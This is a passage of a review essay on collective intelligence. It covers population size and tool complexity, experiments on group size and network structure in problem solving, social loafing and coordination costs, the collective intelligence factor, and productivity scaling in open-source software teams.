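Comparisons of continental societies have produced mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding societies, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. An earlier comparison by Collard and several co-authors found no such relationship among 34 hunter-gatherer societies.

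Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and an analysis of 45 food-producing societies supported the role of population size. The other six did not, and in four of them only environmental risk predicted the complexity of tools. Under this explanation, people who could starve if a hunt fails make more specialised equipment.

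Defenders of the collective brain reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues note that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, whereas the studies used census counts of peoples in constant contact with their neighbours. A band of 200 that trades, marries and feasts with fifty other bands may draw on the skills of 10,000 people. If so, its census size should predict very little. Derex and Mesoudi add that several of the studies reused the same data, so six negative results are fewer than six independent tests.

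This objection has merit, particularly for the coast of western North America, where groups often met and which supplied many of the hunter-gatherer cases. But it only removes evidence against the theory, and neither of the two studies that support the theory separated Henrich's effect from that of specialisation. Larger societies usually have more division of labour. Vaesen and colleagues note that a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that nobody could learn in spare hours, so specialists make a society's tools more complex even though each craft has fewer practitioners. Specialisation could also explain why population size predicts tool kits among farmers but not among hunter-gatherers, who specialise less.

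Evidence from earlier prehistory is even weaker. In 2009 Powell, Shennan and Thomas used a related model to argue that the Upper Palaeolithic transition, a marked increase in the complexity of tools and symbolic objects, came at different times in different regions because their populations reached a sufficient density at different times. Vaesen and colleagues cite later genetic estimates, according to which the transition happened in Africa while populations were shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. Estimates of ancient populations have changed often enough that neither side can rely on them much.

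### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group and decide who sees whose work. In 2013, Derex and three co-authors published an experiment with groups of two, four, eight and 16. They recruited 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The participants watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then made their own over repeated rounds while learning from others in their group. In larger groups, the tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to maintain a variety of tools.

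In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. A fair test of social learning has to account for the advantage that sixteen people would have over two even if they all worked alone.

In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna and three co-authors, each learner could study the work of either one teacher or five from the previous "generation", in a chain of ten generations. Learners with five teachers became steadily better at using an image-editing program, while those with one teacher did not improve. In a companion experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie complicated knots, and skill declined faster when each later learner had only one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, every learner with five teachers outperformed every learner with one. Participants took ideas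 from the next best teachers as well as the best, whereas Henrich's learners copy only the best.

Other results are mixed. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 participants solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups did better. Caldwell and Millen pioneered the method with groups of four, whose members joined and left one at a time while building increasingly tall towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay, as described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*. When they varied group size in 2010, they found no benefit from larger groups. This may be partly because the tasks were easy, since Muthukrishna and Henrich expect group size to matter little when learners can copy almost perfectly.

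In a later experiment with paper aeroplanes, flight distance increased along chains where each person learned from one predecessor, but not where they learned from two or four. Derex and Mesoudi argue that this was a poor test of Henrich's model, because the participants could not choose whom to learn from. Larger groups did produce more variety and better planes to copy, but participants had to watch each demonstrator for a minute and a half, in random order, including those whose planes flew badly. I think the experiment still tells us something about real groups, where finding the expert also takes time.

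*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) tested this cost by comparing arrangements that used the same total working time. Individuals who kept working alone greatly outperformed groups whose members learned from one another. Groups also did no better than chains in which each person took over from the last. They were slightly ahead after 50 minutes of combined time and slightly behind after 100, but neither difference was reliable. Group members had to keep switching between doing the task and looking at others' work, while lone workers simply gained experience.

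For a task that one person can master in an hour or two, adding people may waste time that a single learner would have used better. The collective brain should have an advantage with skills that take longer than a lifetime to develop. No laboratory experiment lasts that long, but researchers can imitate the situation by replacing experienced participants with new ones.

### Do people copy the best?

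Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the model's central assumption, that every learner finds and copies the most skilled person alive. In their simulations of other learning rules, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied the most common technique or only their own parents. When learners copied people at random, population size had an effect only within a certain range. They cited several studies in which people in small-scale societies learned mainly from their parents, and concluded that Henrich's result depends on a way of learning that no ancient population is known to have used.

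Henrich and colleagues answered that the same studies describe learning in two stages. Children first learn from their parents and later from someone more skilled, especially for skills in which people differ widely. Among the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, young people learn from great hunters and respected shamans. In laboratory tasks where some options clearly pay more than others, people also tend to copy successful people rather than the majority. A young hunter can combine the two by picking out the three best hunters in the camp and adopting whatever most of them do.

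Henrich had already considered parents in 2004. If learners copy the expert a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula for the change in skill becomes

p × [−α + σ(0.577 + ln N)]

Learning from parents makes skill change more slowly but leaves the critical population size the same, and Henrich concluded that even a great deal of it does not affect the main result.

That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. This is why the formula gives no change when p is 0. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, and the rest of the derivation stayed the same, the critical size would be exp[(α/σ − 0.577)/p]. For a skill of difficulty 7 and p = 0.5, it would rise from 616 to about 379,000. Children spend years with their parents and probably copy them better than they copy a distant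 expert, so the true figure should be lower than that. But the population a skill requires could still depend heavily on how often people learn outside the family. The reply was right that an occasional expert teacher is enough to make population size matter, but the thresholds in Henrich's paper are probably too low.

Vaesen and colleagues had two further objections. First, a population that loses its best craftsmen might compensate by practising more. Second, people need not abandon a tool when their skill with it declines. If a village's nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100, the villagers might accept the smaller catch, store more food or trade with neighbours rather than switch to simpler hand lines. Both objections are reasonable, and they weaken the model's link between skill and the contents of a tool kit. They count less against the claim that a hard skill is more difficult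 to maintain with fewer learners.

Another objection is that Henrich equated complexity with difficulty of copying when other definitions exist. But as Henrich and colleagues observed, Collard's negative studies counted tools and parts in much the same way as the positive ones. If those counts are a bad measure of complexity, that would weaken the evidence both for and against the theory.

### Population size as an upper limit

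Derex and Mesoudi tried to settle the dispute by separating what creates a need for complex technology from what limits it. A harsh environment gives people a reason to make more specialised tools, while population size and contact determine how complex those tools can become before copying errors undo the improvements. On this view, a large population may have a simple tool kit because it needs nothing more, and environmental risk can predict tool kits well where populations use tools much simpler than the most complex they could sustain. Both researchers had signed the 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, so their proposal is a refinement by supporters of the collective-brain hypothesis, not a neutral assessment.

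They also warned against expecting the effect everywhere. Traps with more parts usually catch more, for example, but longer folk tales are not necessarily better, and larger populations do not have more complex ones. The smaller of two societies can also have more tools for a time, because a growing population may not yet have developed all the techniques it can now support, while a shrinking one may still have techniques that it will eventually lose.

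These qualifications are sensible, but together they make the theory hard to refute. A researcher who finds no correlation between population and technology may have overlooked contact with neighbours, a lack of need or a recent change in numbers. But if population size sets an upper limit on complexity, small, isolated populations should always have simple technology, even though large ones may have any kind, and a simple correlation test misses this prediction. A small society that kept tools as complex as those of its large, well-connected neighbours through many generations of isolation would be a strong counterexample, but neither the Tasmanians nor the Tiwi did so.

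## How much connection helps a group

In Henrich's model, more contact can only help. Researchers who vary the links in a group of fixed size usually describe a network by its average path length, the average number of links that information must cross to get from one member to another. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, an efficient network is roughly one with a short average path. The average path length is 1 in a fully connected group and about 5.7 in a line of 16 people.

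An efficient network spreads good solutions quickly, so everyone can end up adopting a fairly good solution before anyone has found a better one. Suppose four bakers are improving a bread recipe, and each can use any combination of a long rise, a hot oven and a covered pot. Bread made with none of these scores 60. Any one alone scores 40 or less, any two score between 45 and 55, and all three together score 100. Ruth starts with none (60), Ben with the hot oven (30), Dan with the long rise (40), and Carla with both the long rise and the hot oven (50). In each round, a baker who can see a better recipe copies the best one in view. Otherwise the baker changes one choice at random and keeps the change only if the bread improves.

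If all four can see one another's recipes, Ben, Carla and Dan copy Ruth in the first round. Any single change to Ruth's recipe makes the bread worse, so the group stays at 60. If they work in separate pairs, Ruth with Ben and Carla with Dan, Ben still copies Ruth and they stay at 60. But Dan copies Carla, and the two keep experimenting until one tries a covered pot and scores 100. When the pairs later meet, all four get the best recipe.

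If the four are connected in a line, in the order Ruth, Ben, Carla, Dan, the group does better than in the full network but worse than in pairs. Carla has a one in three chance of trying the pot before Ruth's recipe reaches her through Ben. If she fails, Dan has the same chance a round later, so the group finds the best recipe with probability 5/9.

### Lazer and Friedman's simulation

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of this trade-off. Each agent's solution was a string of zeros and ones, like the bakers' yes-or-no choices but longer. Twenty such choices allow about a million solutions. Lazer and Friedman scored the solutions with an NK landscape, a model from genetics. N is the number of choices, not the number of group members, and K is the number of other choices that affect how much each choice contributes to a solution's value. For each choice, the computer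 draws a random score for every combination of zeros and ones that the choice and those K others can take. A solution's value is the average of its choices' scores.

When K is 0, the best setting for each choice doesn't depend on the others, so an agent can reach the best solution by improving one choice at a time. When K is higher, changing one choice alters the value of others, and the landscape has many local peaks, or solutions that no single change can improve. In the extreme case, every choice affects every other and the values are completely random. With 20 choices, a solution is then a local peak if it is better than the 20 solutions that differ from it by one choice, which happens with probability 1/21. That gives about 50,000 local peaks, only one of which is the best solution.

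The agents followed the same rule as the bakers, copying the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own and otherwise trying one random change. On problems with a single peak, efficient networks were faster and their final solutions were just as good. On problems with many peaks, efficient networks had better solutions early on but worse ones at the end. A fully connected group copies its best starting solution at once, so everyone's score jumps, but the whole group then searches around one point. In a line of 100 agents, a solution needs 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other, so agents in different parts of the line have time to climb different peaks before the better solutions spread.

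### Zollman's scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar pattern in models of scientific communities, published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, groups go wrong because of misleading evidence rather than local peaks. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, illustrate the set-up with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they currently prefer, then uses Bayes' rule to update their belief about the new drug, based on their own results and those of colleagues in the network.

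With such a small difference, 1,000 patients on the new drug will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time. If ten fully connected doctors all prescribe it, their combined results will be misleading about 42 per cent of the time, and all ten doctors will then shift toward the old drug. After enough bad luck, everyone may go back to the old drug, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, each doctor sees only two colleagues' results, so everyone is less likely to be misled at once by a run of bad luck. Zollman found that sparser networks took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

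Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that sparse links helped only in a narrow range of them. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent. At that level, the combined results of ten doctors are misleading less than once in a million rounds. Larger groups also gained less from sparse links. With 100 doctors and the original success rate of 50.1 per cent for the new drug, the fully connected network chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

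Fewer links therefore helped only when the group was small, the options were nearly equal and little data arrived in each round. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues argue, there are better remedies than withholding good data from people who have little. A community can keep some members testing the unpopular option, or demand more evidence before abandoning it. A related 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this advice. The ring did better than the fully connected network when agents tried the option they thought inferior 5 per cent of the time, but worse when they tried it 35 per cent of the time.

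### Two experiments with opposite results

In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction on people. Groups of 16 spent 15 rounds searching a map for the most rewarding spot. The map had one main peak and many smaller random bumps. The researchers arranged the groups in eight different networks. Each player always saw the positions and scores of three others, but the average path length between players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87, so information had to travel farther in some networks than in others.

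Groups with shorter paths scored higher, contrary to the simulation. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of the games and found that scores were 4.65 points lower for each extra step of average path length, a difference of about 8 points between the most and least efficient networks. The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because path length varied only between the eight networks. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time if the games are treated as independent, but about 8 per cent of the time under the more cautious test, which counts each network's average as one observation.

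Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the reverse with a different task. They put 144 students into groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Students started with six ingredients and combined three at a time. Certain combinations produced a new ingredient, which made stronger remedies possible. Discoveries followed two separate paths, A and B, each with three levels. To go further, a student had to combine the third-level ingredients from both paths.

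In 12 of the groups, every member could see the other five members' remedies after each attempt. The other 12 groups were divided into pairs, and for the first 36 attempts members saw only their partner's remedies. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own. None of the fully connected groups discovered both third-level ingredients, but seven of the divided groups did, and all seven then combined them. If the arrangement made no difference, a difference this large would occur in only about one in 200 experiments.

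The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70 per cent of the time, so a whole group soon followed the same path. These groups found their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving, because starting again on the other path meant much lower scores for a while. Five divided groups also failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to follow the same path and had nothing to combine when they met.

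Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results:

| | Mason and Watts | Derex and Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per person | three in every network | five, or one plus occasional visits |
| Reaching a better solution | possible from anywhere in one move | requires earlier discoveries |
| Combining two solutions | no special reward | essential for further progress |
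| Length | 15 rounds | 72 attempts |

Derex and Boyd stress the second row. A player stuck on a low hill in Mason and Watts's game could try a distant spot on the next move, giving up one round's score. In the remedy game, a student had to work through three levels of path B before that path was worth anything to someone who had finished path A. The remedy game is probably more like technology, since nobody could have invented a wheelbarrow before the wheel. But it was designed so that a group that agreed early could not succeed, so it shows that full connection can block progress but not how often it does.

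The length of the games matters too. A 15-round game that rewards total score favours a group that finds good solutions quickly, and Lazer and Friedman's efficient networks were also ahead in the early rounds.

Which network performs best can depend on the type of problem, even when the same researchers run the experiments. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason and two co-authors had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores. Networks with tight local clusters did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while those with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration.

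### Copying answers or sharing ideas

Mason and Watts thought people did well in efficient networks because they copied one another only partially and imprecisely, so they kept exploring. How people use their links can matter as much as the shape of the problem. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared two copying rules in simulations. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied their best-performing contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. Under the second rule, there is often no most common solution to copy at the start, so agents keep searching for themselves until several find the same answer.

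Links can also carry ideas instead of finished answers. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated 16 agents on landscapes built by Mason and Watts's method. Each agent could see the value of nearby solutions and of some slightly more distant ones that matched its skill. When copying, an agent adopted the solution of its most successful contact. When collaborating, it kept its own solution and learned which moves its contacts' skills would reveal from there, as when a cardiologist asks a kidney specialist to look at the same patient.

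When the agents only copied, those connected in a line did better than those in a fully connected network, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but the fully connected network did better when they only collaborated. The landscape was the same in both cases, so changing how the agents communicated was enough to reverse the result. On complex problems, agents who only copied found a worse best solution than the same number of agents working alone, although their average score was higher. The fully connected group did best on both measures if it collaborated for at least one round before copying.

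This simulation still needs a direct test with people, but a few experiments bear on it. *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 data science competitions in which participants adopted other people's solutions only if they were better. The groups with inefficient networks won every time, on both the average and the best solution, as Lazer and Friedman's model predicts for people who copy the best.

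In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), by contrast, groups had to solve a mystery by gathering clues and proposing theories. The researchers varied clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. Clustered groups made no more searches than others with the same number of contacts, but they found more new clues per search. They proposed fewer different theories, yet solved the mystery best. In that task, finding more clues seems to have mattered more than considering a wide range of theories.

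The effect of mixing people across a network also depends on whether they differ in ability or in knowledge. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (2019) simulated both kinds of group. Mixing people with different abilities always helped, because specialists keep their own ways of working however long they are in contact. Mixing people with different knowledge helped only in the short run, because they soon all knew the same things.

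### Temporary diversity

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that most of these results follow from the principle that a group should keep exploring several solutions for a while before converging on one. Sparse links are one way to do this. Members can also communicate less often, copy with errors, stick to their own solutions unless another is much better, or slightly distrust outsiders. All of these tend to improve the final solution but delay agreement, so they are poor choices when a decision is urgent.

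The principle explains why sparse networks help in some models and not in others. They are less necessary when members already explore on their own, as people did in Mason and Watts's game. The principle also suggests changing when people communicate instead of whom they can reach. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found in 2018 that groups could do better communicating intermittently than constantly, because the breaks gave people time to explore independently.

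Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that the principle has limits. In their models, members want the same thing and agree on which solution is better, which is often untrue of a government or a company. Defenders of the principle can also too easily explain away an efficient network's success by saying that its members must have stayed diverse for some other reason. Researchers need to measure diversity directly to test the principle properly.

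He and colleagues did so. In the human games, players copied a neighbour's position, or one very close to it, in 54 per cent of moves, and the average distance between players fell from 43 squares to 10. They then had 16 copies of an OpenAI language model, gpt-oss-120b, play a version of the game on the same eight networks. Almost every copy began in the exact centre of the map, and the network made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that told the copies to start at a random position raised their average score by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3.

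With random starts, the agents copied more than people did, in 86 per cent of moves, and ended only two or three squares apart. Shorter paths gave a higher total score, and by the last round the network no longer mattered. This is evidence against the principle that keeping solutions diverse for longer always leads to a better final answer, because longer paths should then have helped agents that copied so often, at least on the harder maps. It is only weak evidence, since the game was short and agents could jump anywhere on the map. The large benefit of random starts does fit the principle, and it suggests that when all members start from the same place, varying their starting points can help more than redesigning the network.

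### Partly divided populations

Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can lose skills, as they do in Henrich's model. This couldn't happen to the pairs working alone in Derex and Boyd's experiment, because students could look up how to make any ingredient they had discovered. In *Divide and conquer* (2018), Derex, Perreault and Boyd simulated populations that could both lose techniques and combine them. A population divided into many small groups invented varied techniques but couldn't keep the complex ones, while an undivided population kept its techniques but produced too little variety to combine. Culture accumulated fastest at an intermediate level of division.

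The best level of connection depends on how readily people abandon what they already have. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools people invent directly grows with the square of population size, and the number they make by combining other tools grows with its fourth power. Joining two equal populations would therefore double their total of directly invented tools and multiply their total of combined tools by eight. Dividing a population leaves it with fewer tools in that model because a tool is more likely to be lost when fewer people can pass it on, and people don't drop one tool merely because they have seen a better one. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, students did abandon weaker lines of work, so contact could destroy variety.

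Populations can stay partly divided without physical barriers. Derex and Boyd cite evidence that people in Fiji were twice as likely to choose to learn from someone if that person came from their own village. The history of Go gives a rough idea of what happens when such divisions weaken. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, the variety of opening moves after the Second World War was greatest when players belonged to many small communities. It declined as they joined fewer, larger groups and began to play online and learn from AI. But players may have dropped some openings because they were bad, so the loss of variety doesn't show that players became less capable.

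More connection reliably helps a group spread what it already knows faster, which usually raises the average member's performance. It is more likely to also improve the group's best solution when members exchange ideas or evidence, keep experimenting, or face a problem they can solve in small steps. It can make the best solution worse when everyone copies whoever is doing best so far and a better approach would need time to develop. The group can then benefit from working in separate subgroups first and sharing results later, provided the subgroups are large enough to keep their skills.

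## The cost of coordination and the intelligence of small groups

In most of these network models, exchanging solutions takes members no time. In a real team, every conversation takes time that people could have spent on the task, and a member who can rely on others may not try as hard. For both reasons, output per member usually falls as a team grows, so the scaling exponent b is below 1.

### Ringelmann's rope

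The oldest measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer. In the 1880s he tested how well people moved a load by different methods, and compared individuals with groups as a side question. For decades psychologists knew his results only from a short 1927 summary in German, until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. Researchers have since named a law for groups of language models after him.

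*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the figures that most textbooks repeat. One person pulled on a rope with a force of 63 kilograms, three people with 160 and eight with 248. Eight people pulling as hard as they did alone would have reached 504, so each contributed 49 per cent of their solo strength. The scaling exponent falls from about 0.85 between one person and three to about 0.45 between three and eight.

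The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Two people, who form one pair, lost about 9 kilograms. Three people, who form three pairs, lost 29, and eight people, who form 28 pairs, lost 256, both also about 9 kilograms per pair. If this rule held for larger groups, the total pull would peak at seven or eight people, and fifteen people would exert no force.

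Later measurements don't follow the rule. In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) had 17 groups of six students pull on a rope in a wooden frame with footrests, so that nobody slipped or pulled at an angle. People pulled at 91 per cent of their solo strength in pairs, 82 per cent in trios and 78 per cent in groups of six. The group's total loss, divided by the number of possible pairs of members, was about half as large in groups of six as in trios.

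### Lost coordination and lost effort

Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, since people in a group don't all pull at the same moment. To find out whether people also try less hard in groups, Ingham and colleagues blindfolded 36 other students and led them to believe that up to five people were pulling behind them. The supposed partners swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. Students pulled 85 per cent as hard as they did alone when they thought they had two partners, and 86 per cent as hard when they thought they had five. Bad timing could not have caused this loss because each student was pulling alone.

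Latané and his co-authors called the loss of effort "social loafing" and measured it with shouting. They gave students blindfolds and headphones, so that each could shout alone while believing that others were shouting too. The table shows output per person in both sets of experiments, as a percentage of what people produced alone:

| Task | Two people | Three people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
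| Rope, real group | 91 | 82 | 78 |
| Rope, imagined group | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| Shouting, real group | 66 | – | 36 |
| Shouting, imagined group | 82 | – | 74 |

In rope pulling, reduced effort accounts for nearly all of the loss in pairs and trios, and for about two thirds of it in groups of six. For shouting, Latané and colleagues attributed half of the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination. The coordination half is a poor measure of teamwork, since most of it occurs because sound waves from different people partly cancel. Six people shouting at full effort would produce only √6, or about 2.4, times the sound pressure of one, which is 41 per cent as much per person. This does not affect the loss in imagined groups, where one person shouted alone but believed others were shouting too.

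One explanation for loafing is that people share the credit. If a group of N divides a reward equally, each member gets only 1/N of what their own extra effort earns. Schimmel and Daniel's overview of later research, *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, reports that people loaf less when others can identify and judge their contribution, and when the task matters to them. The loss from loafing therefore depends on how a team is run as well as on its size.

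### Counting the channels

Coordination costs are harder to avoid because they come from the number of people who need to keep in touch. If all n members of a team talk to one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 channels. In a hierarchy where everyone except the head reports to one person, they need n − 1. The last column of the table assumes that each member spends ten minutes a week with every colleague:

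| Members | Channels if all talk | Channels in a hierarchy | Weekly hours of talking per member, if all talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 | 83 |

If each member of a team spends 10 minutes of a 40-hour week coordinating with every other member, the team's total time left for work peaks at 2,420 hours, with 120 or 121 members. Beyond that, each new member takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes, and at 241 members nobody has any time left to work. Frederick Brooks warned of this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late project makes it later.

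Few teams need a channel between every pair of members. If the work divides into parts that barely affect one another, each member has to talk to only a few others, and the number of channels grows in proportion to the team's size. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the worst case, which applies to work where any change can affect everyone.

A hierarchy reduces the number of channels by routing more communication through the people at its hubs. If 499 people report directly to one head, and each asks one question a day that takes five minutes to answer, the head needs nearly 42 hours a day to answer them all. Adding managers so that nobody has more than eight direct subordinates limits each person to nine channels. But at least 63 of the 500 people must then manage others, and a message between two workers in different branches may have to pass through five other people.

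These managers reduce the head's workload only if they settle most questions themselves or condense what they pass on. Otherwise all 499 questions still reach the top. Condensing loses detail, and a manager's misunderstanding affects everyone below, much as the errors of a few prominent people spread through the centralised networks that Becker and colleagues tested. AI teams face the same trade-off. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work together, and the agents developed hierarchies in which leads became information hubs.

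### Teams against separate workers

A team can correct mistakes and avoid doing the same job twice, so falling output per member doesn't by itself show that people should work alone. Mao, Mason and colleagues measured both effects in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016). They gave 47 teams of between one and 32 people an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage. The score combined the share of a team's reports that were correct with the share of known events the team found.

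People in the largest teams put in about 30 per cent less effort on average than people working alone. Members of large teams also spent more of their time deleting irrelevant tweets, which is easy, and less on working out what had happened and where. Larger teams still scored higher overall, though many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate.

To test whether working together helped, the researchers combined the reports of people who had worked alone to create artificial teams of up to 18 people. Small real teams generally did worse than the artificial ones. Real teams of 16 or more did better, averaging 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.348 for artificial teams of similar size.

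That advantage depends on how the separate reports were combined. The artificial teams consistently found more of the real events but also kept every duplicate and mistake. One editor checking the pooled reports might have removed much of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that a large group needs some way to correct its members' work, but weaker evidence that the members all have to work together from the start.

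### Is there a general ability of groups?

Teams of the same size can perform very differently. Some psychologists think this reflects a general ability of groups, similar to intelligence in individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c, in two studies with 699 people.

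In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments, and then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with a design task. The main factor explained 43 per cent of the variance in group scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, while the next factor explained 18 and 20 per cent. A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

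The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The first study calculated c from five tasks, so the main factor would explain at least 20 per cent of the variance even if scores on the tasks were unrelated. The researchers found an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks, which is enough to raise this to (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42 per cent.

Woolley and colleagues found three stronger predictors of c than members' intelligence:

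| Predictor | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Unequal number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |

The effect of the proportion of women was largely due to women's higher scores on the emotion test. These correlations don't show that changing a group's habits would make it more capable. For example, a few people may dominate the conversation because the rest have nothing useful to add.

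*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) argued that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. The original data give some grounds for doubting that c is very general. In the first study, c accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in groups' scores on reasoning puzzles but only 14 per cent in brainstorming and 18 per cent in moral reasoning, even though all three tasks were used to calculate it.

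Other critics accept that groups perform consistently but attribute this to their members' intelligence. According to *High-performing teams*, Bates and Gupta found that average individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. The collective intelligence factor may also depend on how people communicate. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017) reports that researchers did not reliably find it in groups that worked online.

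*Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied to Credé and Howardson, but *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a better answer from a larger analysis. It combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor, c. How well members worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by individual skill and then group composition. These results make it more likely that groups differ in some general way, but they also give individual skill a larger role than the 2010 results suggested. Woolley was also an author of the 2021 paper, so it is not an independent check on her earlier work.

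Even if c is real, these studies cannot establish returns to scale in large groups. The groups in the 2021 analysis had about four members on average, and c ranks groups against one another without measuring what an extra member adds. Some of the habits that go with a high c would be impossible in a large group. An hour of conversation shared equally gives each person 12 minutes in a group of five, but only about seven seconds in a group of 500.

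### Ants and people in a maze

Individuals and large groups are usually difficult to compare because they tend to face different problems. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had ants and people move a large, awkward load through a maze, a problem that both can tackle alone or together.

Larger groups of ants did better than single ants. The magazine Nautilus describes the groups as having a collective memory, because they kept moving in one direction long enough to avoid repeating mistakes. By contrast, a group of people who could communicate performed only about as well as its average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Kowatek's *Ants vs. humans* reports that people could lose their advantage in trials where the researchers restricted speech and gestures,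 and that ants did better in some cases.

Communication therefore helped people, but only enough to bring a group up to the level of its average member. The group would probably not have beaten its best member. Although ants gained from working together, a large group of them still found the puzzle harder than one person did. Someone who can see the whole maze and plan a route has little to gain from more people holding the load, while a single ant has far more room for improvement.

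### Do open-source teams get more productive as they grow?

Researchers can study bigger teams through open-source software projects, which keep a public record of who changed what code and when. They have drawn opposite conclusions from these records.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, estimated a scaling exponent of about 4/3 for projects with between five and a few hundred active developers, though the figure varied widely between projects. With that exponent, doubling the number of developers would multiply output by about 2.5. If it held from five developers to 300, each person in a team of 300 would produce almost four times as much as each person in a team of five.

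*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes a 2016 study by Scholtes and colleagues of 58 major software projects with more than 30,000 developers. Output per developer fell strongly as teams grew, and it fell more in projects where growth led more developers to edit the same code. This suggests that coordination was part of the cause, although the records can't prove it.

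In response, Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) accepted that most research on groups had found falling productivity, but argued that open source must offer production gains to succeed as a way of organising work. That may be true without b exceeding 1, because people will join a project that gives them software they could not build alone, even if each writes less code than before.

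The choice of whom to count can produce either result. Suppose a project has a fixed team of ten. In a quiet week, four of them are active and make three changes each, a total of 12. In the week before a release, eight are active and make five changes each, a total of 40. Comparing the two weeks gives an exponent of 1.7 because more people worked, and worked harder, before the deadline, even though the team didn't grow.

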